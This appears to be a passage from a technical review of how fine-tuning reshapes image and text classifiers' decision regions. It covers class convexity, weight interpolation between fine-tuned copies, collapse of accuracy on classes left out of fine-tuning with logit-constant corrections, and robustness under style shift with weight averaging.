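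Convexity matters for unfamiliar inputs because a convex region cannot have a hole in it. If a truck's features lie on the line segment between those of two beagles, every linear head that labels both dogs "beagle" must also label the truck "beagle".

### Convexity rises after fine-tuning

Tětková and colleagues took measurements on five kinds of data. All five source models had trained without labels and had not learned the classes in the data, so the researchers used linear probing to get their decision regions. The table gives the percentage accuracy after linear probing and after full fine-tuning.

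| Data | Source model | Classes | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 46.8 | 83.6 |
| Wrist movements | ResNet for motion data | 4 levels of activity | 72.2 | 77.0 |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 spoken digits | 64 | 99.9 |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 topics | 60 | 68.9 |
| Blood cell images | I-JEPA | 8 cell types | 85.3 | 93.5 |

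Convexity was well above the random baseline in every source model, and fine-tuning generally raised it further. For blood cells, graph convexity levelled off at 78.4% in the source model and 98.9% in the target model, against a baseline of about 12%. In several domains, graph convexity stayed below 100% even at the last layer, where Euclidean convexity is perfect. Tětková and colleagues suggest that this is because some classes consist of separate clumps of data, and the shortest path between clumps runs through a different class.

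The "before" regions come from linear probing, so the comparison is between two ways of training on the same classes. After full fine-tuning, inputs of the same class lie closer together than they did in the source model. Some of the rise in graph convexity may reflect the rise in accuracy, since a head that misclassifies half the photographs will often give different labels to near neighbours of the same class.

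The measurements also cover only familiar inputs. The test examples came from the same collections as the fine-tuning data, and the source models for photographs and blood cells had already trained on those collections without labels. Fine-tuning included every class, so the results don't show what happens to the region for a class that fine-tuning leaves out, such as trucks.

### Convexity as a predictor of accuracy

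Tětková and colleagues also asked whether the target model more easily recognises classes that form more convex regions in the source model. They compared each class's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall (the share of its inputs labelled correctly) afterwards. The correlations are 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. Squaring them shows that a straight-line relationship explains only about 5% or 6% of the variation in recall, although they describe the association as strong in the preprint.

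A revised version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. According to its Supplementary Materials, graph convexity explains 26.8% of the variation in recall when all five kinds of data are pooled. When each kind is analyzed separately, it explains 69.0% for wrist movements, 18.3% for blood cells, 12.1% for text, 7.2% for photographs and 0.8% for speech.

The pooled figure of 26.8% is hard to interpret because pooling compares convexity scores across domains. The preprint warns against this, since the scores depend on the number of classes and the amount of data. Some of the 26.8% may therefore come from differences between kinds of data rather than between classes.

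The 69.0% for wrist movements comes from only four classes, and four points with no underlying relationship would fit a line at least that well about one time in six. For speech, there was almost nothing to predict because the target model classified nearly every digit correctly.

The photographs provide the best evidence, with 1,000 classes and a correlation of about 0.27. A correlation of that size over so many classes is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it leaves 93% of the variation unexplained. Jensen (2025) writes in *Peeking inside AI brains*, the university's announcement of the article, that convexity "can predict how well that model will perform after finetuning". This is true as an average tendency, but the correlation is far too weak to tell a developer which classes the target model will get wrong.

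### Fine-tuned copies of one source model

Another way to find out how much a fine-tuned model depends on its source model is to fine-tune the source several times and compare the copies. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) did this in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it to identify five diagnoses in chest X-rays and to recognize 345 kinds of object in photographs, clip art and quick drawings. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights.

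They conclude that two copies fine-tuned from the same source make similar mistakes, and their X-ray results support this. Among X-rays that at least one model of a pair misdiagnosed, the share that only one model got wrong was 24% for the fine-tuned pair and 30% for the pair trained from scratch on the first diagnosis. The fine-tuned pair also had the lower share on the other four diagnoses. Accuracy was similar for both kinds of model, so it does not explain the difference.

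The clip art results are less clear. Exactly one of the two fine-tuned models was wrong on 1,203 images, compared with 1,631 for the pair trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned models also made many fewer mistakes in total, with an accuracy of about 74% against 58%. Of the images that at least one model in a pair got wrong, exactly one model was wrong on 28% for the fine-tuned pair and 23% for the other, so by this measure the fine-tuned models' mistakes overlapped slightly less.

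Neyshabur and colleagues also compared features before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score where 1 means identical apart from rotation and scale. On X-rays, similarity fell steadily from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.05 in the last group of layers, so the features that reach the head had little in common with the pre-trained model's. On clip art, similarity did not fall steadily, and the last group scored 0.50. How much the late features change evidently depends on the new task.

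Their clearest result concerns the weights. Take two trained models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and build a series of mixtures:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Mixing the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a much worse network. The rise in loss between one set of weights and the other is called a barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues found barriers between models trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. They generally found none between fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained network, and some mixtures were slightly better than either copy. They describe such copies as lying in one basin, a region of weights where the loss is low throughout. Performance also improved partway between a model fine-tuned on clip art and one fine-tuned on photographs.

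If the loss is low along the line, every mixture classifies most of the test images correctly. The copies may still differ by any amount on images unlike those in the test set.

### Copies that agree on familiar inputs and differ on others

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues found differences of this kind in language models. They studied 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, that had been fine-tuned on MNLI. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples.

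For each pair of copies, Juneja and colleagues calculated the height of the barrier, where $L$ is the loss on familiar text:

$$\text{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Bigl[L\bigl(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\bigr) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Bigr]$$

They then defined the distance between two copies as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. Grouping the copies by this distance gave groups of 88 and 12, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between the two.

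To see whether the groups behaved differently, they used HANS, a test made of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In one set, the second sentence reuses the words of the first but does not follow from it, as in "The nurse called the driver" and "The driver called the nurse". A model that relies on shared words will wrongly answer that the second sentence follows.

| Group | Accuracy on familiar text | Accuracy on reused words |
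|---|---|---|
| 88 copies | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| 12 copies | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The two groups differed by half a percentage point on familiar text, but the larger group scored about 20 points higher on the unfamiliar pairs. It still did not do well on them, since guessing would score 50%, and its members varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The smaller group tended to do better on another set of pairs, in which the second sentence repeats a grammatical unit of the first, such as "The train is late" after "If the train is late, we will walk". Juneja and colleagues infer that the larger group had learned shortcuts based on grammar, and the smaller group shortcuts based on words alone.

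On a second task, recognising paraphrases, the copies again fell into groups, but the groups' scores on the unfamiliar test differed by only about one point out of 100. On a third, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one copy out of 48 stood apart, and it did better than the rest on unfamiliar sentences. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pre-training, showed no clear groups. Probing first, which also limits feature distortion, largely removed the groups in BERT. Juneja and colleagues expected this, because probing gives every copy about the same head before the rest of the network starts to change.

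All 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT share one source model, so any number computed from that model alone, including its confidence, is the same for every copy. A developer therefore has to test a particular copy to find out whether it belongs to the group that gets 30% of these pairs right or the group that gets 10%.

### Sensitivity near the boundary

Two models with the same accuracy and nearly the same boundary can respond very differently to small changes in their inputs. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, show this on a toy problem in which a small network separates two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. They measure sensitivity as the largest factor by which the network's hidden layers can stretch a tiny change in the input.

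Two copies of the trained network were each trained for another 1,000 passes through the data, one with the ordinary loss and the other with three terms added to it. The first term makes sensitivity fall with distance from the boundary, and the second suppresses any sensitivity that has no effect on the output. The third penalises departures from the original model's logits, which holds the boundary roughly in place.

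Panahi and colleagues then compared each of 4,813 test points with the nearest point on the boundary. After ordinary training, 924 were more sensitive than their boundary point, compared with 6 after training with the extra terms. Accuracy was 96.96% before this further training, 96.94% after the ordinary version and 96.96% after the version with the extra terms.

They also estimated how far each test point was from the boundary. The median was 0.95 after ordinary training and 2.18 with the extra terms. This looks as though the boundary had moved away from the data, but the estimate is the size of the logit divided by its slope:

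$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\ell(x)|}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|}$$

The estimate equals the true distance only if the slope stays the same all the way to the boundary. For a one-dimensional input with a boundary at zero, the logit $\ell(x) = x$ gives an estimate of 2 at $x = 2$, which is correct. The logit $\tanh(x)$ has the same boundary but flattens out away from zero, so the estimate at the same point is 13.6. Since the method holds the boundary in place and flattens the network's response away from it, much of the increase from 0.95 to 2.18 probably comes from the flattening.

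The same two shapes appear in the paper's theory. For two bell-shaped classes of equal size and spread, Panahi and colleagues prove that ideal training with squared error gives a logit shaped like $\tanh$, which is most sensitive at the boundary. Ideal training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, gives a straight-line logit with the same boundary but equal sensitivity everywhere. With three classes, the sensitivity of the probabilities can even have a local minimum at points on the boundary where all three classes are almost equally likely. Mapping where a network is most sensitive therefore does not necessarily locate its boundaries.

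The crescents experiment is evidence that accuracy can fail to reflect a large change in local geometry. We can't infer from it what fine-tuning usually does, because both copies continued training on the original data and one used a loss designed to produce the change.

### The space between and beyond the data

All of these measurements start from data points, which occupy very little of the input space. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to estimate how large the rest of a decision region is. The method relies on the fact that two flat surfaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In three dimensions, a line usually meets a plane, because 1 + 2 = 3, but two lines usually miss each other.

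Fort and colleagues take a training image that is not in the target class and choose $d$ random directions in which to change it. They then search this $d$-dimensional slice for an image to which the network gives the target class a probability of at least 50%. They repeat the search with new slices and different values of $d$. If $d^*$ is the smallest number of directions at which the search reliably succeeds, the target class's region has an effective dimension of about $D - d^*$, where $D$ is the dimension of the input space.

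CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and the decision regions of a well-trained network had more than 3,000, but about 98 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among photographs of one class. Almost all of each region therefore consists of images unlike any photograph in the dataset, and the network still assigns them to a class with a probability of 50% or more.

Fort and colleagues also applied the method to a Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but they did not compare the fine-tuned model with its source model. That comparison would need either a source model with the same classes or a new head like the ones Tětková and colleagues trained.

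The convexity scores cover little of this space. The Euclidean measure tests points on lines between familiar inputs, and the graph measure tests only the inputs themselves. Yousefzadeh found that even ordinary test images can lie outside the region that the training data enclose. A truck shown to a dog classifier may well lie further outside it, and a score for the space between dog images doesn't indicate how the classifier will label the truck.

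## Experiments that leave classes out of fine-tuning

In *Holistic Transfer*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens to classes left out of the fine-tuning data. They took a classifier trained on the full list of classes, fine-tuned it on only some of them in a new setting, and tested it in that setting on all of them. The fine-tuned model kept an output for every class.

The main test used Office-Home, which contains images of 65 classes of object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on one style and fine-tuned it on 30 of the 65 classes in another. Two further tests were closer to real use. In FEMNIST, a network that had learned handwritten characters from 40 people adapted to each of ten new writers, whose few samples did not cover every character. In iWildCam, a network trained on pictures from wildlife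 cameras at 53 locations was fine-tuned on earlier pictures from each of 21 new locations and tested on later ones.

The table gives percentage accuracy before and after ordinary full fine-tuning.

| Test | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 65.7 → 22.4 | 63.9 → 53.5 |
| FEMNIST | 65.0 → 35.6 | 84.7 → 82.7 |
| iWildCam | 26.4 → 1.9 | 35.7 → 35.4 |

Accuracy on the fine-tuned classes rose in all three tests, but overall accuracy fell. A small case study by Tu and colleagues shows why this could be dangerous. They fine-tuned CLIP on six kinds of non-toxic fungi and left out a toxic look-alike of each. Accuracy on the non-toxic fungi rose from 23.3% to 63.3%, but the model also labelled 96.7% of the toxic ones non-toxic, up from 46.7% before fine-tuning.

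They treated the lost accuracy as forgetting and changed the training to prevent it. They froze the head, penalised changes in the model's relative preferences among absent classes, and discouraged the features from collapsing into a few dimensions. They also averaged updates from several subsets of the fine-tuning classes, so that changes specific to one subset would tend to cancel and the change of style would remain. Together, the four measures brought accuracy on absent classes back to 66.5% on Office-Home. Linear probing before full fine-tuning, which had helped Kumar and colleagues with new styles of the same classes, made the forgetting worse here, with 15.6% accuracy on absent classes.

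Mai and colleagues, nine of whom had worked on the earlier study, then asked which part of the network ordinary fine-tuning had damaged. They used Office-Home and VTAB, both from that study, and added two variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-S contains sketches of all 1,000. For both variants, they took a ResNet-50 that had learned the classes from photographs and fine-tuned it on a random half of the classes. The VTAB test used eight image collections, including flowers, pets and satellite pictures. For this test they started from CLIP, with a head built from the class names, and again left about half the classes out of fine-tuning.

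On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S together, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 23.5% to 81.3% on the classes it included and lowered it from 23.8% to 3.5% on the classes it left out.

### Two factors in one probability

To find the damage, Mai and colleagues split the softmax into two factors. Let $S$ be the set of fine-tuned classes and $U$ the set of absent ones. For an absent class $c$,

$$p_c = \frac{\sum_{k\in U} e^{o_k}}{\sum_{k\in S} e^{o_k}+\sum_{k\in U} e^{o_k}} \times \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_{k\in U} e^{o_k}}$$

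The first factor is the probability that the picture belongs to one of the absent classes. The second is the probability that it belongs to class $c$, given that it belongs to one of them.

Suppose a source model can classify cats, dogs, trucks and buses, and we fine-tune it only on cats and dogs. The table gives its logits for a picture of a truck.

| Model | Cat | Dog | Truck | Bus | Any absent class | Truck, if absent |
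|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Target | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Target, with 2 added to the absent logits | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The target model classifies the truck as a cat. Its "truck" logit still exceeds its "bus" logit by the same amount as before, because both fell by 2. The boundary between trucks and cats has therefore moved past the picture, but the picture remains on the truck side of the boundary between trucks and buses, at the same distance in logits. Adding any constant above 1.5 to the logits of the two absent classes restores the right answer.

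Real networks behaved much like this. When Mai and colleagues restricted the models' predictions to the absent classes, accuracy on those classes rose after fine-tuning, from 24.6% to 37.9% on ImageNet-R and from 29.6% to 55.2% on ImageNet-S. It also rose for all six pairs of styles in Office-Home, by at most 5.5 points. In VTAB it rose on five collections and fell by at most 3.1 points on three. So most of the collapse came from the first factor, which is that the highest logit among the fine-tuned classes usually exceeded the highest among the absent ones.

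### Adding a constant

The correction follows directly. One adds the same number $\gamma$ to every absent logit and picks the highest score:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \bigl(o_c + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[c\in U]\bigr)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c\in U]$ is 1 for an absent class and 0 for any other. Adding the constant to correct misclassified trucks can cause some cats to be classified as trucks. A cat picture whose "cat" logit exceeds its "truck" logit by 2.2 is still classified correctly with a constant of 2. If the difference is only 1.2, every constant large enough to correct the truck in the example also makes the network classify the cat as a truck.

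A developer who has no pictures of the absent classes cannot test different constants on them, so Mai and colleagues proposed two ways to choose a constant using the fine-tuning data.

For each fine-tuning picture, the average logit gap is the average logit of the incorrect fine-tuned classes minus the average logit of the absent classes. The two averages were similar in the source model, so the gap after fine-tuning estimates how much the absent logits have dropped relative to the incorrect fine-tuned ones. For example, if "cat" and "dog" are fine-tuned classes and "truck" and "bus" are absent, a cat picture with logits of 5 for "cat", 1 for "dog", −1 for "truck" and −2 for "bus" has a gap of 1 − (−1.5) = 2.5. The constant is the mean gap over all the fine-tuning pictures.

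Pseudo cross-validation sets aside some of the fine-tuning classes as if they were absent, fine-tunes a copy of the source model on the rest, and finds the constant that balances accuracy between the two groups. It does this three times with different splits, then applies the chosen constant to the real target model.

Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on fine-tuned classes, then on absent classes. The constant in the fifth row was tuned on the test data, so that row indicates the accuracy a well-chosen constant could achieve.

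| Model | ImageNet-R and -S | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 23.5 / 23.8 | 59.3 / 57.4 | 61.8 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 / 3.5 | 86.4 / 39.1 | 88.3 / 22.4 |
| With constant from average logit gap | 80.3 / 30.5 | 85.3 / 48.2 | 87.7 / 44.9 |
| With constant from pseudo cross-validation | 60.1 / 54.0 | 47.1 / 67.8 | 82.3 / 63.1 |
| With constant tuned on test data | 73.6 / 47.6 | 75.6 / 62.8 | 79.1 / 66.9 |
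| The four training changes of 2023 | 62.1 / 23.1 | 83.9 / 43.5 | 78.2 / 66.6 |
| Fine-tuning on all classes | 72.4 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 81.3 | 81.2 / 82.9 |

The average logit gap gives a conservative correction. On ImageNet-R and -S, it raised accuracy on the absent classes by 27 points and lowered it on the fine-tuned classes by one point, but much more recovery was possible. The constant tuned on test data raised accuracy on the absent classes by 44 points and lowered it on the fine-tuned classes by just under eight. Pseudo cross-validation raised the first by about 50 points and lowered the second by 21. On VTAB, pseudo cross-validation overcorrected. Accuracy on the fine-tuned classes fell by 39 points, and overall accuracy fell from the uncorrected model's 62.8% to 57.4%.

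Even with that constant, the absent classes scored about 22 points lower than in a model fine-tuned on every class. The constant therefore accounts for most of the collapse but does not replace training data from the absent classes.

Comparisons at a single constant depend on how it was chosen. Mai and colleagues also varied the constant over its whole range, plotted accuracy on absent classes against accuracy on fine-tuned ones, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better set of trade-offs. On ImageNet-R and -S, the area was 0.083 for the source model, 0.317 for the model with the four training changes and 0.439 after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also had the largest area on the other two benchmarks, though it only slightly exceeded the 2023 method on Office-Home (0.632 against 0.618).

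### Whether the features survive

A network can stop predicting a class even when the network's features haven't changed. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, a paper on making a trained model lose what it learned from a whole class of data. They subtracted 15 from the bias of one class in a CIFAR-10 network and changed nothing else. Accuracy on that class dropped from 93.2% to zero, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 95.5% to 96.1%.

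In real fine-tuning the features do change, so Mai and colleagues tested them without the network's head. They set aside some labelled pictures of every class, including the absent ones, and averaged the features of each class to get a mean $\mu_c$. They then gave each test picture the class with the nearest mean:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_c \left\| \frac{z}{\|z\|} - \mu_c \right\|$$

If fine-tuning had mixed up the features of trucks and buses, their means would lie close together and this classifier would confuse them.

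On ImageNet-R and -S, its accuracy on absent classes rose from 32.5% with the source features to 50.5% with the target features. On Office-Home, it rose from 73.7% to 75.8% overall but fell slightly for two of the six pairs. In VTAB, it fell by 3.6 points on the flower collection and by less than 1.3 points on two others.

This test needs labelled pictures of the absent classes, so it measures what someone could recover from the features with new data. It also cannot establish that the information came from pre-training, because features learned from other classes may separate a class that the network has never seen. Unlearning studies have since measured the size of this effect. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), four unlearning methods cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on one class to about zero, but a new linear head on the same features recovered the class 70% to 83% of the time. A new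 head also recovered the class 45.1% of the time from a network trained from scratch without it, far above the 10% expected from guessing. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) likewise describes new heads that recover classes from a retrained network.

The nearest-mean test lacks a similar control, so some of its accuracy may not come from what the source model learned about the absent classes. The test that restricts the old head to absent classes is stronger evidence on this point. The head's weights for "truck" come from pre-training on trucks, and the test doesn't refit them to new pictures. They can distinguish trucks from the other absent classes only if the target model's features for trucks still match them. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also found most of the change in the last layer, where unlearning mainly turned the head's weights away from the forgotten classes and left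 their features in the layers below.

### Why the absent logits fall together

The usual classification loss accounts for both the fall in the absent logits and the survival of their order. As Zheng and colleagues show, one step on a picture with features $z$ changes the weights and bias of an absent class $c$ by

$$\Delta w_c = -\eta\, p_c\, z, \qquad \Delta b_c = -\eta\, p_c$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. An absent class is never the right answer, so every step lowers its bias. The weights of all absent classes move in the same direction, away from $z$, and only the size of the step differs, in proportion to $p_c$. In a ResNet the features are never negative, so these changes to the head cannot raise an absent logit for any picture.

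The dog and truck photographs from the theory section, with features (2, 1) and (1, 2), illustrate the size of these changes. Suppose the model assigns the dog photograph probabilities of 0.5 for "beagle", the correct class, 0.45 for "collie", 0.03 for "truck" and 0.02 for "bus". With a learning rate of 0.1, one update to the head on the dog photograph raises the truck photograph's "beagle" logit by 0.25 and lowers its "truck" and "bus" logits by 0.015 and 0.010. Its "truck" logit therefore falls by 0.265 relative to "beagle" but by only 0.005 relative to "bus".

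Mai and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks, where the weight changes of absent classes pointed in nearly the same direction and those of fine-tuned classes pointed in different ones. They also scored how well fine-tuning preserved the pattern of similarities among the classes' weight vectors, with 1 meaning no change. On ImageNet-R and -S, the score was 0.999 for absent classes and 0.969 for fine-tuned classes, and the figures on Office-Home were nearly the same.

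The weight vectors of fine-tuned classes also grew longer than those of absent classes, which raises the fine-tuned classes' logits. Giving all the vectors the same length raised accuracy on absent classes only from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home, and from 3.5% to 3.8% on ImageNet-R and -S. The vectors' directions also affect the logits, and adding a constant to the absent classes' logits offsets the effects of both length and direction.

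### Why the features can improve

It is less obvious why training on other classes should make the features of absent classes better. Mai and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a single linear layer, $z = Ux$. One step on $N$ fine-tuning pictures $x_i$ changes the features of an absent-class picture $x$ to

$$z_{\text{new}} = z - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of $x_i$. The absent picture's features therefore move most in the directions that reduce the loss on the fine-tuning pictures most similar to it. If a sketch of a truck has an inner product of 0.8 with one fine-tuning sketch and 0.2 with another, the first pulls on it four times as strongly, given gradients of equal size.

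Suppose sketches of buses and trucks differ from photographs in the same way, with outlines in place of shading. Fine-tuning on bus sketches then corrects the features for that difference, and much of the correction also applies to truck sketches. In a toy example with four clusters of points, Mai and colleagues shifted the clusters sideways and fine-tuned on two of them. The features of each cluster left out moved with those of the nearest fine-tuned cluster, and all four clusters stayed distinct.

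The formula describes the same mechanism that causes feature distortion in Kumar and colleagues' linear model. This mechanism determines how the features of an unfamiliar input move, and the outcome depends on whether that movement suits the input. The argument for improvement depends on the assumption that the new style affects similar classes in similar ways.

This also helps to explain why two results on freezing the head seem to conflict. Tu and colleagues found that freezing it raised accuracy on absent classes in Office-Home from 22.4% to 43.4%. But Mai and colleagues found that it made the features worse. Nearest-mean accuracy on absent classes was 69.5% with a frozen head, compared with 75.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 73.7% in the source model. They suggest that training still has to lower the logits of absent classes on the fine-tuning pictures, and that with the head frozen,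 it can only do this by changing the features. Freezing the head therefore improves accuracy on absent classes if the logits are left uncorrected, but leaves less for a correction to recover.

### Where the recovery is weaker

A random half of 1,000 classes includes classes similar to almost everything in the other half, but a developer may fine-tune on a much narrower set, such as dogs. Mai and colleagues tested narrower sets on ImageNet-S by fine-tuning only on dogs (118 classes), mammals (218) or animals (398). The trade-off curve was still better than the source model's, but it improved less than with random classes. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of transferring what the network learns from animals to things like televisions and trucks. Gains were also smaller when the fine-tuning set had very few classes, especially on Office-Home.

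The results also depend on the optimizer. With stochastic gradient descent, the results on Office-Home held over a thousandfold range of learning rates. Adam and other optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight matched gradient descent at low learning rates but gave noticeably worse results at high ones. The architecture also affects the size of the bias. On ImageNet-S, a Vision Transformer's accuracy on absent classes fell only from 21.9% to 19.3%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 23.4% to 5.3%.

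The clearest exception is iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife camera pictures. Accuracy when choosing only among absent classes fell from 33.9% to 27.3%, and the area under the trade-off curve fell from 0.156 to 0.130. Adding a constant to the absent classes' scores cannot restore the source model's accuracy here, because the fine-tuned model is worse at ranking those classes against one another. Mai and colleagues attribute the decline to the time gap between the fine-tuning and test pictures, since seasons and animal populations change.

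*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by an overlapping group, supports this caution. The team collected data from 546 cameras. They repeatedly fine-tuned BioCLIP 2, a model pre-trained on images of living things, on all the pictures so far and then tested it on the next period. At 20 cameras selected to cover a range of difficulty, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 53.2%, while the original model without fine-tuning averaged 75.8%. Fine-tuning with low-rank updates and a loss that compensates for rare species averaged 82.2% and beat the original model at 15 of the 20 cameras.

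Adding a constant to the logits of absent and rare species could bring further gains, but Jeon and colleagues chose the constant that worked best on the test pictures. They regard choosing it in advance as an open problem. Absent classes also don't fully explain why ordinary fine-tuning can do worse than the source model, since it still did so at 214 of the 546 cameras when the training pictures came from every period.

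Adding a shared constant to the absent classes' logits also doesn't correct mistakes between two absent classes, because it raises both logits equally. Tian, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models*, found that models like CLIP often mistake one class for another but rarely make the reverse mistake, and that light tuning corrects this for the tuned classes but not for the rest. They argue that such tuning mainly changes the directions that separate the tuned classes and leaves relations among the others largely stable. This is consistent with the near-uniform updates in Mai and colleagues' networks, but the argument assumes that the other classes' features change little on average.

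Longer training may reduce this stability. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy on unseen classes eventually declined during fine-tuning, while its logits kept moving away from the source model's. In Mai and colleagues' tests, accuracy among absent classes rose in the first few passes through the data and then stayed level.

Fixed corrections have recovered much less in language models. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) compared 14 pairs of models before and after further training that had made them worse at predicting ordinary web text. A separate constant for each of the 4,096 most frequent word pieces recovered less than 10% of the loss in every pair. Rescaling all the logits as well recovered up to 36%, but only about 1% in models that had trained further on mathematics. This problem differs from restoring trucks to a classifier because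 web text does not divide cleanly into absent and fine-tuned classes. The small recovery also does not mean that the rest of the lost ability is gone. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), for example, describes abilities that seemed lost after fine-tuning on one task and came back after fine-tuning on another.

The logit corrections for absent classes all require the old head, so only the findings about features apply to a network with a new head. Those findings come mostly from experiments in which fine-tuning introduced a new style. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-S and Office-Home, the absent-class test pictures had the same new style as the fine-tuning pictures, and Mai and colleagues did not test whether the target model still recognised the absent classes in the old style. So even if training on other sketches improves the features for truck sketches, training on photographs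 of dogs, which teaches no new style, may not improve the features for truck photographs.

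## Tests on the same classes in a new style

When only the style of the pictures changes, accuracy is enough to measure the effect of fine-tuning. Researchers usually fine-tune a network on ImageNet photographs and test it on other collections with the same classes. Two of these are ImageNet-R (renditions) and ImageNet-S (sketches), which Mai and colleagues used for fine-tuning but which serve only as tests here. Three others contain photographs: ImageNetV2, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure; ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes; and ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

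### Extra robustness that fades

Networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on these collections too, so a high score on sketches may only mean that a network is good at recognising objects in general. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, corrected for this by comparing each network with ordinary networks of the same ImageNet accuracy. They converted accuracies to log-odds and fitted a straight line through the results of many fully trained networks. For a network with ImageNet accuracy $a$, the line predicts an accuracy $\beta$ on the new collection:

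$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = A\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a} + B$$

Effective robustness is the network's actual accuracy on the new collection minus $\beta$. For ImageNetV2, the fit gave $A = 0.9225$ and $B = -0.4896$.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) evaluates a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 61.9% on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts 55.4%, so its effective robustness was 6.5 points. After fine-tuning, it scored 81.3% on ImageNet and 70.9% on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts 70.4%, so its effective robustness was 0.5 points. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by nine points but removed nearly all of the effective robustness.

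Andreassen and colleagues tracked this loss through training. They took large ResNets pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and tested them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness peaked partway through and then declined, while accuracy was still rising on both ImageNet and the new collection. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness. By the end of fine-tuning, the pre-trained networks had lost theirs on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

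The network may lose its effective robustness because it forgets its pre-training data. To test this, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with and without ImageNet pictures mixed in. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without the ImageNet pictures, but only to 63% with them. Mixing them in preserved no additional effective robustness, so a network can keep most of its accuracy on its old classes and still lose its advantage on shifted pictures.

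### Averaging the source and target weights

CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures before any fine-tuning, because a developer can build its head from the class names. The source and target models then have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, and Wortsman and colleagues simply averaged them:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{source}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{target}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

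The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. The table gives its percentage accuracy for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model. The last column is the mean over all five shifted collections.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (source) | 68.3 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 80.1 | 52.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 54.1 | 63.5 |
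| 0.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 63.0 |
| 0.6 | 82.4 | 77.2 | 53.4 | 61.9 |
| 0.8 | 82.5 | 72.7 | 51.0 | 58.9 |
| 1 (target) | 81.3 | 65.6 | 46.3 | 53.8 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged model beat both originals on ImageNet and on each of the five shifted collections. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, calculated as before, was 1.9 points, well below the source model's 6.5, but its accuracy was much higher. The pattern was the same for a larger CLIP model, where mean accuracy over the five collections was 73.3% for the source, 68.6% for the target and 76.9% for the equal average.

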